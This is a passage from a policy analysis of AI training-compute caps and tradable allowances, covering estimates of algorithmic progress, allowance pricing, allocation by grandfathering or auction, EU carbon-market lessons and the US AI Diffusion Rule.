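where k shows how much extra compute helps and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would mean multiplying it by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

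The estimate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to k, which measures how much extra compute helps. If compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives algorithmic progress of about 4× a year, and using Llama 3.1 gives about 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out.

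*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 into capability levels using an index of test results. At each level, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least compute. The median across levels was 16× a year, and a mean weighted toward the levels he trusted was about 60×. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, and some of the lines were fitted to only two or three models. He forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

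A critic commenting on Scher's post suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training had driven the result. When Scher removed them, the mean fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Two other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and recent models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer. Even so, the critic's own forecast for one capability level implied a 13-fold drop in a year, far above the historical 3×.

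### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it was distilled from and needed about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up, but it doesn't let the leading developer surpass its own best model. A government that wants to limit the most capable model should therefore focus more on estimates of progress at the frontier, and one concerned about how many developers can match an earlier frontier model should look at estimates of catch-up.

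Better data explains another part. Developers now filter their training text carefully, use AI to write more of it, and pay for data aimed at particular skills. Epoch AI suspects that this accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. In its review, it estimates the overall rate at about 10× a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It also notes that this rate looks strange over a longer period, because it implies that training DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient than training GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a quite similar design.

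For a cap, the most important question is whether the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Suppose a new training method saves a factor of 10 in compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP and a factor of 20 in a run of 10^26. A developer that moves from the smaller run to the larger one doubles its gain without inventing anything, and anyone who tracks gains only by date will record the doubling as algorithmic progress. If the cap keeps the developer at 10^25 FLOP, its gain from the method stays at a factor of 10.

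*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that better algorithms have saved more compute at larger scales. In its experiments, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of language model, grew from about 8× to 29× as the models got better. Total gains are less than 100× at small scales but 3,360× when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Over the same series of models, gains grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but don't grow relative to ordinary transformers.

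If that is right, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would also stop part of the measured algorithmic progress. But the evidence is weak, because the largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. That period is the closest thing to a trial of a fixed cap, and it suggests that much progress would continue under one.

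### Three years under a fixed cap

If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute per FLOP by a constant factor r each year, a fixed cap in FLOP allows r³ times its original effective compute after three years. The table also shows what would happen to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute after three years | FLOP then needed for today's 10^26 model |
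|---|---|---|
| 3× (history, 2012–2023) | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1,000 times | 10^23 |
| 16× (Scher, median) | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60× (Scher, weighted mean) | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Ten thousand of the chips in the earlier example, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need about 290 days to train the original model. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, the same ten thousand chips could train an equally capable model in 11 days three years later. Over the same three years, improvement of 6× a year would let a hundred chips do it in about four and a half months, and 60× a year would let a single chip do it in two weeks.

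The last of these rates is not a reliable forecast for the leading developer's next model, because Scher's data cover little more than two years and describe developers catching up with models that others had already built. But even the lowest rate in the table would turn a strict cap into a loose one. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a regulator would have to cut a cap of 100 units to 3.7 units in three years to hold effective compute constant. At 6× a year, the cap would have to fall to less than half a unit.

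A fixed cap would still greatly slow the growth of effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute behind the largest models has grown about 5× a year. If all covered compute grew that fast and algorithms improved 3× a year, effective compute would grow 3,375-fold in three years without a cap and 27-fold with one. The delay would be shorter if algorithmic progress is closer to 10× a year.

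Algorithmic progress also weakens the scheme's coverage. A government would probably exempt small developers to keep the administration manageable. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that as training becomes more efficient, small, unmonitored clusters may be able to train dangerous models. Cutting the cap for large developers would not prevent this, so the government would also have to lower the exemption threshold. If a single consumer chip were enough, Barnett thinks controlling compute would no longer work.

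### What happens to the price of an allowance?

Developers buy compute for the capability it gives them, so their demand depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is the number of units they use. Suppose that one more unit of effective compute is worth

k(AC)^(−1/η),

where k measures how valuable capability is, and η is the elasticity of demand. If the cost of effective compute falls by 1%, developers want about η% more of it. A unit of actual compute provides A units of effective compute, so it is worth A times as much:

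value of a unit of compute = A × k(AC)^(−1/η) = k·A^(1−1/η)·C^(−1/η).

In this formula, progress in algorithms has two opposing effects on the value of a unit of compute. It raises the value because each unit achieves more, and lowers it because developers already have more effective compute, which makes adding to it less valuable. Overall, the value rises when η is above 1, falls when η is below 1, and stays the same when η is exactly 1.

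A developer also has to pay for chips and electricity. If h is the cost of running one unit, the most it will pay for an allowance is

allowance price = k·A^(1−1/η)·C^(−1/η) − h,

with C equal to the cap. If the result is negative, developers don't want all the allowances and the price is zero. Cheaper hardware lowers h, so it raises the price whatever the value of η, provided that the cap is tight enough for allowances to have a price.

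In an illustrative case, the cap is 100 units, and each unit is worth $60 million and costs $35 million to run, which gives the $25 million allowance of the earlier example. Algorithms then become twice as efficient. After that, chips become 1.3 times cheaper to run, about one year's improvement in computing performance per dollar according to data that Barnett cites.

| Allowance price, in millions of dollars | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
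|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Algorithms twice as efficient | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Chips also 1.3 times cheaper to run | 58 | 33 | 3 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The price in the last column is zero because, with η at 0.5, a unit of compute is now worth only 30 million dollars, less than it costs to run. Developers therefore use about 93 of their 100 units, but those 93 provide as much effective compute as 185 did before. The price is a poor guide for the price controls discussed in a later section, because it has collapsed even though the industry can train far more capable models.

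History gives only weak evidence about η. Effective compute has become much cheaper, and developers have responded by using more compute, which is consistent with η above 1. But investment and competition grew over the same years, so k was probably rising too, and the two effects are hard to separate. η could also differ between a developer racing to build the best model and one that needs a model for a specific job.

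If one developer improves faster than the others, η also determines how compute is divided. Trade continues until an additional unit is worth the same to every developer. If k and h are equal across developers, each developer's compute is then proportional to A^(η−1). Suppose that η is 2 and two developers share 100 units, but the first is twice as efficient. The first will hold 67 units and the second 33, so the first will have four times as much effective compute. Total effective compute is then about 167, compared with 150 if each had used 50 units. Trade further raises the effective compute possible under the cap by moving allowances to the developer with the better algorithms. If η were 0.5, the more efficient developer would sell allowances instead.

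### Does scarce compute speed up algorithmic progress?

Economists call research that a high price encourages "induced innovation". It is one of the main arguments for pricing carbon, because cheaper ways to cut emissions make it easier for the government to lower the cap later. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies in the EU ETS with similar companies outside it, and found that the regulated companies patented more low-carbon technologies without a decline in their other patents.

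A compute cap creates the same incentive, but while innovation in the carbon market makes the government's goal cheaper to reach, here it makes the cap less effective. If the first developer in the earlier example finds a way to train its models with 10% fewer FLOP, it frees 6.5 of its 65 units, worth about 160 million dollars at the market price. Another developer buys and uses them, so the industry still performs 100 units of compute but gets more capability out of them.

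The strength of the incentive to improve algorithms also depends on η. A 1% improvement is worth 1% of the number of units in use times the value of each. Under the cap in the illustration, that is 1% of 100 × 60 million, or 60 million dollars to the industry. Without a cap, developers would add units until another was worth only its running cost of 35 million dollars. With η at 0.5, they would use about 131 units, and the same improvement would be worth 46 million dollars. With η at 2, they would use about 294 units, and it would be worth 103 million. The cap increases the total reward for better algorithms only if η is below 1, because it makes each unit more valuable but reduces the number in use. A cap could still encourage algorithmic research when η is above 1, since developers that can't expand their training runs have fewer other ways to get ahead and may move staff and money into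 it. This simple model ignores that effect.

Research into algorithms also uses compute, so a cap could make it harder. Barnett tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models. For each one, he estimated from the original paper how many FLOP the experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a hardware limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

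An allowance price would hardly have deterred past research on algorithms. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. If an allowance covered 10^25 FLOP and cost 25 million dollars, the researchers would have owed about 100 dollars. But the compute used to develop algorithmic innovations has risen about 2.5× a year among those that needed a significant amount, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Allowances for that much would cost 2.5 million dollars, which a large developer could easily afford but a university might not.

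The catalogue counts the experiments researchers published but omits their failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than it records. But researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. A few innovations may also have produced most of the efficiency gain, so half of the innovations need not account for half of the gain. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

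*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is more hopeful for anyone who wants a cap to last. If the best methods show their advantage only in large runs, researchers limited to small ones may overlook them, and developers under a cap can't get the full benefit even of methods they know. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most past innovations would never have happened if computing had stayed expensive, and that scarcity pushes researchers towards small adjustments with no lasting value. The transformer is a difficult case for both sides, because its inventors needed very little compute to develop it but much of its advantage appeared only at scale.

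DeepSeek's success doesn't settle whether chip shortages make developers more efficient, though Bornstein and Bedi present it as proof. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. But Epoch AI points out that this is less surprising if training everywhere becomes several times more efficient each year, especially if DeepSeek also distilled other companies' models. In Barnett's catalogue, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, although developers tend to cite their own work. The company clearly did original research on efficiency, but showing that export controls caused it would require knowing what DeepSeek would have done with as many chips as its American rivals.

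## Should allowances be given away or auctioned?

A cap makes the right to train a model worth money. In the two-developer example, 100 allowances at 25 million dollars each are worth 2.5 billion dollars a year. The developers' owners get that money if the government gives the allowances away, and the public gets it if the government sells them. Some ways of giving allowances away also change how much compute developers want to use and how easily a new company can enter the industry.

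### Grandfathering, benchmarking and auctioning

Under grandfathering, each developer receives free allowances in proportion to its past use. Bornstein and Bedi give the rule in *AI Cap-and-Trade* as

A = γ × H,

where H is the firm's use in a base period and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the allocation over time. The developers in the example used 90 and 60 units before the cap. A cap of 100 makes γ two-thirds, so they would receive 60 and 40 allowances.

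Benchmarking gives each firm allowances equal to its output multiplied by a standard rate. Suppose the rate is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Two steelworks that each make 100 tonnes of steel would each get 150 allowances. If one emits 140 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other 200, the first can sell 10 allowances and the second must buy 50. According to *AI Cap-and-Trade*, regulators have set the standard at 90% of the average company's efficiency, or at the level of the best 10% of companies making the product.

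In an auction, each developer submits the number of allowances it would buy at each price. The regulator finds the price at which total demand equals the cap, and in the simplest design every winner pays that price. In the example, the price is 25 million dollars, and the developers buy 65 and 35 allowances.

### Why a free allowance still costs something to use

A developer that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. Let V(q) be the value of using q units, p the market price and A the number of allowances the developer received free. Its profit is

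V(q) − p(q − A) = V(q) − pq + pA.

The value of the free allowances, pA, doesn't depend on q, so the number of free allowances doesn't affect how much compute the developer uses. Bornstein and Bedi's model gives the same result.

This holds only if nothing the developer does can change A. Bornstein and Bedi's formula breaks the condition by basing later allocations on current use, which is known as updating. If one more unit of use adds s allowances to next year's allocation, and a dollar next year is worth δ today, the effective price of using a unit falls to

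p(1 − δs).

With δ at 0.9 and s at 1, using a unit costs the developer only a tenth of the market price. Developers use more compute if the total number of allowances can grow, as it can under that formula. If the total is fixed at 100, they instead bid the price of an allowance up to 250 million dollars, at which point a tenth of it equals 25 million. The developers still use 65 and 35 units, because updating subsidises both equally.

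The higher price does harm in other ways. An entrant with no free allocation must pay 250 million dollars for its first unit, mostly for the claim to future allowances. An established developer that doesn't want to sell to a rival has a reason to waste its spare allowances. A pointless training run using one unit would cost 35 million dollars, as in the previous section's illustration, and would secure an allowance next year that is worth 225 million today.

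Bornstein and Bedi cite research finding that grandfathering encourages less investment in energy-saving technology than other allocation methods. This makes sense if companies expected the regulator to choose a later base year, because a company that cut its emissions now would then receive fewer allowances later. It would be surprising if companies believed their allocations were permanently fixed.

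Hahn and Stavins include such conditional allocations among the circumstances in which the initial split affects the final result.

### Europe's experience with free allowances

The EU directive required governments to give away at least 95% of allowances in the pilot phase and at least 90% in the second. Power companies then raised their prices as if they had paid for the allowances.

At a carbon price of 20 euros a tonne, a gas-fired power station that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour uses 8 euros' worth of allowances for each megawatt-hour. The owner could sell those allowances instead, so the plant will run only if the electricity price covers the fuel and the 8 euros. When that plant sets the market price, all other generators also receive the extra 8 euros. A nuclear plant, which needs no allowances, keeps the full amount, as does the gas plant if it received its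 allowances for free.

*CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated how much of the carbon cost reached electricity prices. It combined statistical estimates from market prices with simulations of the power market, and found pass-through of 60% to 100%. The rate depended partly on how much carbon the price-setting plant emitted. The statistical estimates covered only the first year or so of trading, when fuel prices were also changing, so the effect of carbon is hard to isolate.

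Fabra and Reguant (2014) had better data for *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, which used hourly prices and companies' individual bids in the Spanish electricity market from before and after the carbon market opened. On average, a one-euro increase in the price-setting plant's carbon cost raised the electricity price by more than 80 cents, and at peak hours by about a euro. The bids also indicated that companies counted free allowances at close to their full market value. Fabra and Reguant say pass-through was high because electricity demand barely responds to price in the short run and companies submit new bids all the time. Pass-through could be much lower in other industries.

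Free allocation had therefore enriched power companies without protecting their customers. Since 2013, the EU has made generators buy their allowances, apart from some in lower-income member states. It still gives manufacturers free allowances based on benchmarks, because a steelmaker that raises its prices may lose customers to foreign competitors that pay nothing for carbon. The EU calls the resulting shift of production and emissions abroad carbon leakage.

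A manufacturer that closes its plant loses its free allocation. Without that condition, it could sell the allowances and move production abroad. Tying the allocation to output weakens the incentive to produce less, which the EU accepts in exchange for keeping factories open.

The carbon border adjustment replaces this protection. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the emissions from making goods that enter the EU from 2026, at a price that follows the EU carbon price. They may deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, free allocation for these goods falls by 2.5% in 2026 and ends in 2034.

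### Would AI developers pass on the cost, or leave?

AI developers would find it harder than power companies to pass the cost of allowances on to customers. A power station needs more allowances for every extra megawatt-hour it sells, while a developer surrenders allowances once, for training, and can then serve any number of customers. Once the model is trained, that cost is sunk and gives the developer no new reason to raise prices. Customers would pay more mainly if the cap left them fewer good models to choose from.

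In the example, which ignores any change in what customers pay, the cap costs the two developers a combined $625 million a year even if all their allowances are free, and $3,125 million if they have to buy them. Free allocation would therefore weaken their opposition without giving them the windfall that power companies received.

But the example also leaves out rivalry among developers, who spend part of their training budgets just to keep up with one another. A cap would stop them all from escalating this spending, as a cartel agreement would, and it might raise their profits even before counting the value of any free allowances.

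Bornstein and Bedi hope that free allowances will prevent "AI leakage", the relocation of training to other countries, which is the AI equivalent of carbon leakage. Moving a training run is easier than moving a steelworks, since a developer can rent chips abroad and send the finished model back over the internet. Free allowances would discourage this only if a developer lost them by training elsewhere, and that condition would bring back the incentive to use more compute at home.

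Relocation also requires available computing capacity in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025 and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. A cap in the United States would therefore cause less relocation at first than the same cap in a small country. This advantage may not last, because limited grid capacity and slow permitting are holding back American construction.

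A government could make relocation pointless by applying the cap to sales. Any developer that wanted to offer a model in the country would have to surrender allowances for its training, wherever that took place. This is equivalent to a border adjustment, and it should be simpler than the European one because inspectors would check a few large models instead of millions of tonnes of goods. However, they would need reliable records from foreign data centres, and a model that anyone can download has no importer who could be required to surrender allowances. The rule would also do little to slow a foreign developer that is willing to give up the market.

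### Grandfathering and the race for a base year

Grandfathering gives the most free allowances to the developers that used the most training compute before the base year. If the safety concern is that companies are racing, this would give the largest reward to the companies that raced hardest.

Giving allowances away could also start another race, this time to use more compute in the year that determines each developer's share. Suppose the government announces that next year's use will determine how it divides 100 free allowances a year for five years. At 25 million dollars each, the allowances are worth 12.5 billion dollars in total, and each unit of compute used next year earns that sum divided by total use. At the uncapped total of 150 units, that is about 83 million dollars per unit.

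If the developers take the reward per unit as given, each adds units until the loss on the last one equals the reward. They stop at a total of 250 units, where the reward is 50 million dollars per unit. The first developer uses 140 units instead of 90, and the second uses 110 instead of 60.

| Base year | First developer | Second developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units used if the base year is already over | 90 | 60 | 150 |
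| Units used if the base year is still to come | 140 | 110 | 250 |
| Yearly allowances if the base year is already over | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Yearly allowances if the base year is still to come | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Loss on the extra training, in millions of dollars | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

*Illustrative figures.*

The developers waste 2.5 billion dollars to move four allowances a year from one to the other. Those allowances are worth 500 million dollars over five years, so even the developer that gains them is worse off. Meanwhile, a policy meant to limit training has increased it by two-thirds. Two developers that took account of their own effect on the total would still race, though somewhat less.

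The remedy is to choose a base year that ended before anyone expected the scheme. This works fairly well in carbon markets, because a steelworks' emissions don't change much in three years. But the compute used to train the largest AI models grows about fivefold a year, so figures from three years ago would describe an industry operating at less than 1% of its present scale and leave out every developer founded since. The regulator would also have to rely on developers' own accounts of old training runs, which nobody audited at the time and which each developer would gain by overstating.

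An early base year keeps developers from increasing their compute use to gain more allowances in the first allocation, but not in later ones. Once a government has given out allowances according to past use, developers will expect the next allocation to work the same way, unless the law commits the government to auctions from a certain date.

### What would a benchmark for AI measure?

A benchmark needs a measure of output that is separate from the thing being capped. Bornstein and Bedi use FLOP, which works to some extent for a cap on electricity, but under a cap on training compute it would give developers more allowances the more they used.

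Other measures also have problems. If the regulator counted the text that a developer's models produce, the developer could generate text that nobody wants. Revenue is harder to fake, but allocating by revenue would reward companies for charging high prices and give nothing to one that publishes its models free. Scores on capability tests come closest to measuring what training produces, but allocating by them would give the most allowances to the developers of the most capable models, which a government is likely to worry about. Developers also already tune their models to such tests.

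Even if the regulator could measure output perfectly, training compute per unit of output would be a poor standard. Emissions per tonne is a meaningful standard for steel because each additional tonne requires additional energy. But a model that took 10 units to train might serve a thousand customers or a hundred million. Its training compute per customer depends on how popular it is, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from that figure about how efficiently the developer trained it.

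Equal shares would avoid the need for a measure. Bornstein and Bedi object that it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, no more than a small company such as Harvey AI, because OpenAI might have to turn users away. Their objection concerns inference, where the number of users matters directly. For training, OpenAI could buy the allowances it needed if the market worked, but every small company would be entitled to the same valuable free allowances, and many new companies would form to collect them. Benchmarking is the least practical of these methods for training compute because no standard that works for AI developers has emerged.

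### Auctions, entrants and purchase limits

An auction requires no record of past compute use and no measure of output. It also reveals what allowances are worth, which would be useful to a regulator with no earlier market to learn from.

Google already uses a market to distribute training compute within the company. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes the system, which allocates several hundred thousand AI chips, a double-digit percentage of Google's total, among teams across its business units. The system shows that prices can direct training work on a very large scale. But Google's teams have the same owner, which wants the chips to go wherever they earn the most. In an allowance auction, a developer bidding against its competitors may gain from keeping them short of compute.

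Critics usually complain that auctions favour companies with plenty of capital. In the example, the second developer has to pay 875 million dollars before its new models have earned anything. A large technology company can pay this from its profits, while a start-up has to persuade investors to cover it. The government could reduce this disadvantage by collecting the money when developers surrender their allowances instead of at the auction, but it would then bear the risk that some fail before paying.

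Grandfathering is worse than auctioning for a new company, which has no past compute use and so has to buy every allowance from the companies it hopes to compete with. In an auction, it buys from the government at the same price as everyone else.

Large bidders could still shut out small ones by buying more than they need. A purchase limit makes this harder. Suppose no developer may hold more than 60 of the 100 allowances. The first developer gets 60 instead of 65, and the second gets 40 instead of 35. The total value of the compute falls slightly, from 5,225 million dollars to 5,200 million. Government revenue falls much further, from 2,500 million to 2,000 million, because the second developer now sets the price, and its 40th unit is worth only 20 million dollars. The limit has to cover allowances bought later from other developers as well, or the first developer would buy the other five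 after the auction. It must also treat a developer, its subsidiaries and its close partners as a single holder.

The regulator could also reserve some allowances for entrants. The EU set aside 5% of its allowances for new installations in the third phase of its emissions trading system. Five allowances out of 100 would be enough for four training runs of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of the model in the first section. But at a market price of 25 million dollars each, free allowances would attract companies that only planned to sell them. The regulator could forbid resale and take back whatever an entrant hadn't used by the end of the year. That would give up some of the benefit of trade, which seems acceptable for 5% of the total.

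Academics mostly need an exemption rather than an allocation. For experiments as small as those behind the original transformer paper, the paperwork would cost far more than the allowances. A university that wanted to train a large model could apply to the same reserve as the start-ups, perhaps with a duty to publish its results.

How auction revenue is spent can also determine who supports the scheme. Plan A would pay it to citizens as a dividend, and Christoph would spend part of it in countries that lack auditors. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare ways of sharing the gains from AI that could do all human work. They treat Plan A's permits for building computers and robots as equivalent to a tax on that capital combined with a basic income. This makes incomes more equal, but the same few people still own the machines.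 Growiec et al. think permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies have to buy them before building anything.

Giving allowances to AI companies for free would enrich a very small group, because company ownership is highly concentrated. One estimate puts the Gini coefficient for ownership of publicly traded shares in the United States above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

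The evidence favours auctioning nearly all training-compute allowances, with a limit on holdings and a small reserve for entrants. If developers could block the scheme unless they received some allowances free, a fixed and shrinking allocation based on an early year would do the least damage.

### Dividing a cap between countries

States that share a cap must also decide how to divide the allowances among themselves, and the results vary greatly with the rule they choose. If they divided 100 allowances according to the location of advanced clusters in May 2025, the United States would get almost 75. If they divided them by population, it would get about 4, while China would get 17 and India 18. Equal shares for all members of the United Nations would give each country about half an allowance.

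If countries can trade allowances, the way they are split between countries should affect only who gains or loses money, as it does between companies. But governments that regard each other as military rivals may refuse to trade, and then the split determines who trains what. Suppose the first developer in the example is American and the second Chinese, and neither government allows sales to the other.

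| Rule for the split | American developer receives | Chinese developer receives | Units used | Total value, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 60 | 40 | 100 | 5,200 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Population | 19 | 81 | 79 | 3,330 |
| Any rule, with trade | – | – | 100 | 5,225 |

*Illustrative figures.*

Under the population rule, the Chinese developer has 21 allowances that it doesn't want and the American developer can't buy. A government that mainly wants less training might welcome unused allowances, but the American government would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that cut its developer from 90 units to 19.

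This is a serious objection to Plan A, which needs the United States and China to agree. Neither past use nor population nor equal shares is an obvious basis for agreement between them. Plan A would also cap robots, which makes the bargain harder. China has more robots and the United States has more AI chips, so each government would favour allocation by past use for whichever it has more of and oppose it for the other. The two could trade a concession on robots for one on compute, but they would have to negotiate the numbers without a principle to guide them.

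States could hold a joint auction and divide the revenue rather than the allowances. Poor, populous countries with no AI developers would then have a reason to join. This would suit a coalition of friendly states, but it wouldn't satisfy two rivals who care more about relative capability than about revenue.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest any government has come to rationing AI compute between countries is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The United States could attempt this alone because it controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the following limits, in chips of that time:

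| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 allied countries | None |
| Any one small order elsewhere | About 1,700 chips, outside the country's quota |
| All ordinary buyers in another country | 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States |
| A company with national approved status | 320,000 chips over two years, outside the country's quota |
| A company from a close ally with universal approved status | Up to 7% of its global AI computing capacity in countries around the world |

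China and other "countries of concern" were not eligible for any of these quotas. Export Compliance Daily lists the 18 allies, most of which were in western Europe. The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, counted the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that gives more weight to operations with more bits. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed puts the quota for a country at 790 million TPP, or about 15,800 for each of the 50,000 chips. The quota therefore limited the combined speed of the chips installed in a country, but not how long they ran or what they trained. If 50,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second for a year, they would perform about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent of 63 allowances.

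Outside the allied group, BIS gave countries equal quotas. India and Iceland each had a quota of 50,000 chips, or about one chip for every 29,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders. A country that didn't need its quota couldn't sell it to one that did. Within a country, each licence BIS approved used up part of the quota, so the first companies to apply had the advantage.

The exceptions were large enough that no country had a real cap. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company that gained approved status received its own quota, and its chips no longer counted against the country's. The more approved companies a country attracted, the more chips it could import. A table in *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, shows company quotas also rising eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025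 to about 5.1 billion in 2027.

Small orders could also have added up. The White House said they made up the overwhelming majority of chip orders, many from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The exception applied to each customer every year, so 30 customers ordering 1,700 chips each could have imported more than the country's whole quota. The same exemption would weaken a training cap even more. By the calculation above, 1,700 chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so 47 exempt organisations could use up a cap of 100 units. An exemption for academics would have to be much smaller or have a limit on its total.

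Nobody can say how well the quotas would have worked, because companies never had to comply with them. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries it had placed in a second tier. The rule formally rescinding it took effect only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

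The United States has since moved from country quotas towards conditions on particular buyers and uses. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the capacity of about 760 of the chips in the country quotas.

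The Commerce Department has considered charging other large buyers a kind of price. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a proposal under which anyone planning a cluster of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have to promise to invest in American AI infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted such terms, agreeing to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar spent on data centres at home. Matching investment at that rate would roughly double the cost of a large cluster, but unlike an auction, it would not limit the number of clusters.

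## Why do first caps tend to be too loose?

Allowances are worth nothing if the cap exceeds what firms would have used anyway, no matter how a government hands them out. The EU carbon market twice had far more allowances than firms needed, first because governments had poor data and generous forecasts, and then because demand collapsed. A compute cap could be too loose for either reason, and a collapse in demand is the greater danger in an industry whose use of compute grows several-fold a year.

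### How Europe set its first cap

In the pilot phase, each government wrote a national plan that set its own total and divided it among its power stations and factories. The EU-wide cap was the sum of these totals. The plans were due in March 2004, nine months before trading began.

Governments knew their national emissions from fuel statistics, but few knew what each plant emitted. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, studied ten countries and found that only Denmark, which already had a carbon trading scheme, had no serious data problem. The others mostly asked companies for figures, often without the legal power to demand them. Where earlier records existed, they could differ from the new figures by up to 20%. Officials cross-checked what they received, but companies knew that higher past emissions would bring them more free allowances.

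Governments then had to project these figures forward to 2005–07. None wanted a total far below expected emissions, so most caps were close to the forecast, where a small forecasting error can make a cap ineffective. If a government forecasts emissions of 104 million tonnes and sets its cap 2% lower, the cap is about 102 million. If emissions would have been 100 million without the scheme, the cap does not reduce them.

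The European Commission could reject a plan, and it cut the proposed totals by 290 million allowances over the three years. That still left a cap of 6,542 million tonnes, according to *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Actual emissions were 6,093 million tonnes, about 7% less.

### The price crash of 2006–07

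For more than a year, companies traded allowances without knowing how much the whole system emitted. An allowance cost 29.20 euros on Monday 24 April 2006. The next day, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted, and the price fell by about 10%. France and part of Belgium then reported surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than expected. By Friday the price was 13.35 euros, a fall of 54% in four days. The full data, published on 15 May, showed 2005 emissions about 4% below the allowances issued for that year.

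A Commission official quoted in IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) said the figures provided "a much better fact-based platform on which to proceed". They did for the next cap, but the pilot allowances had already been issued. Ifri's *Which lessons have we learned* reports that the price of these allowances stayed near 15 euros until September, then fell to below 20 cents in 2007.

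The price fell so far because companies couldn't carry pilot allowances into the second phase. Close to the final deadline, a spare allowance was useful only if the whole market turned out to be short, so its price should have been roughly

chance of a shortage × (penalty + price of a second-phase allowance).

The penalty was 40 euros, and second-phase allowances traded at 25 to 28 euros for some time, so avoiding a shortfall was worth about 65 euros. By this rough calculation, a price of 20 cents meant traders saw about a 0.3% chance of a shortage.

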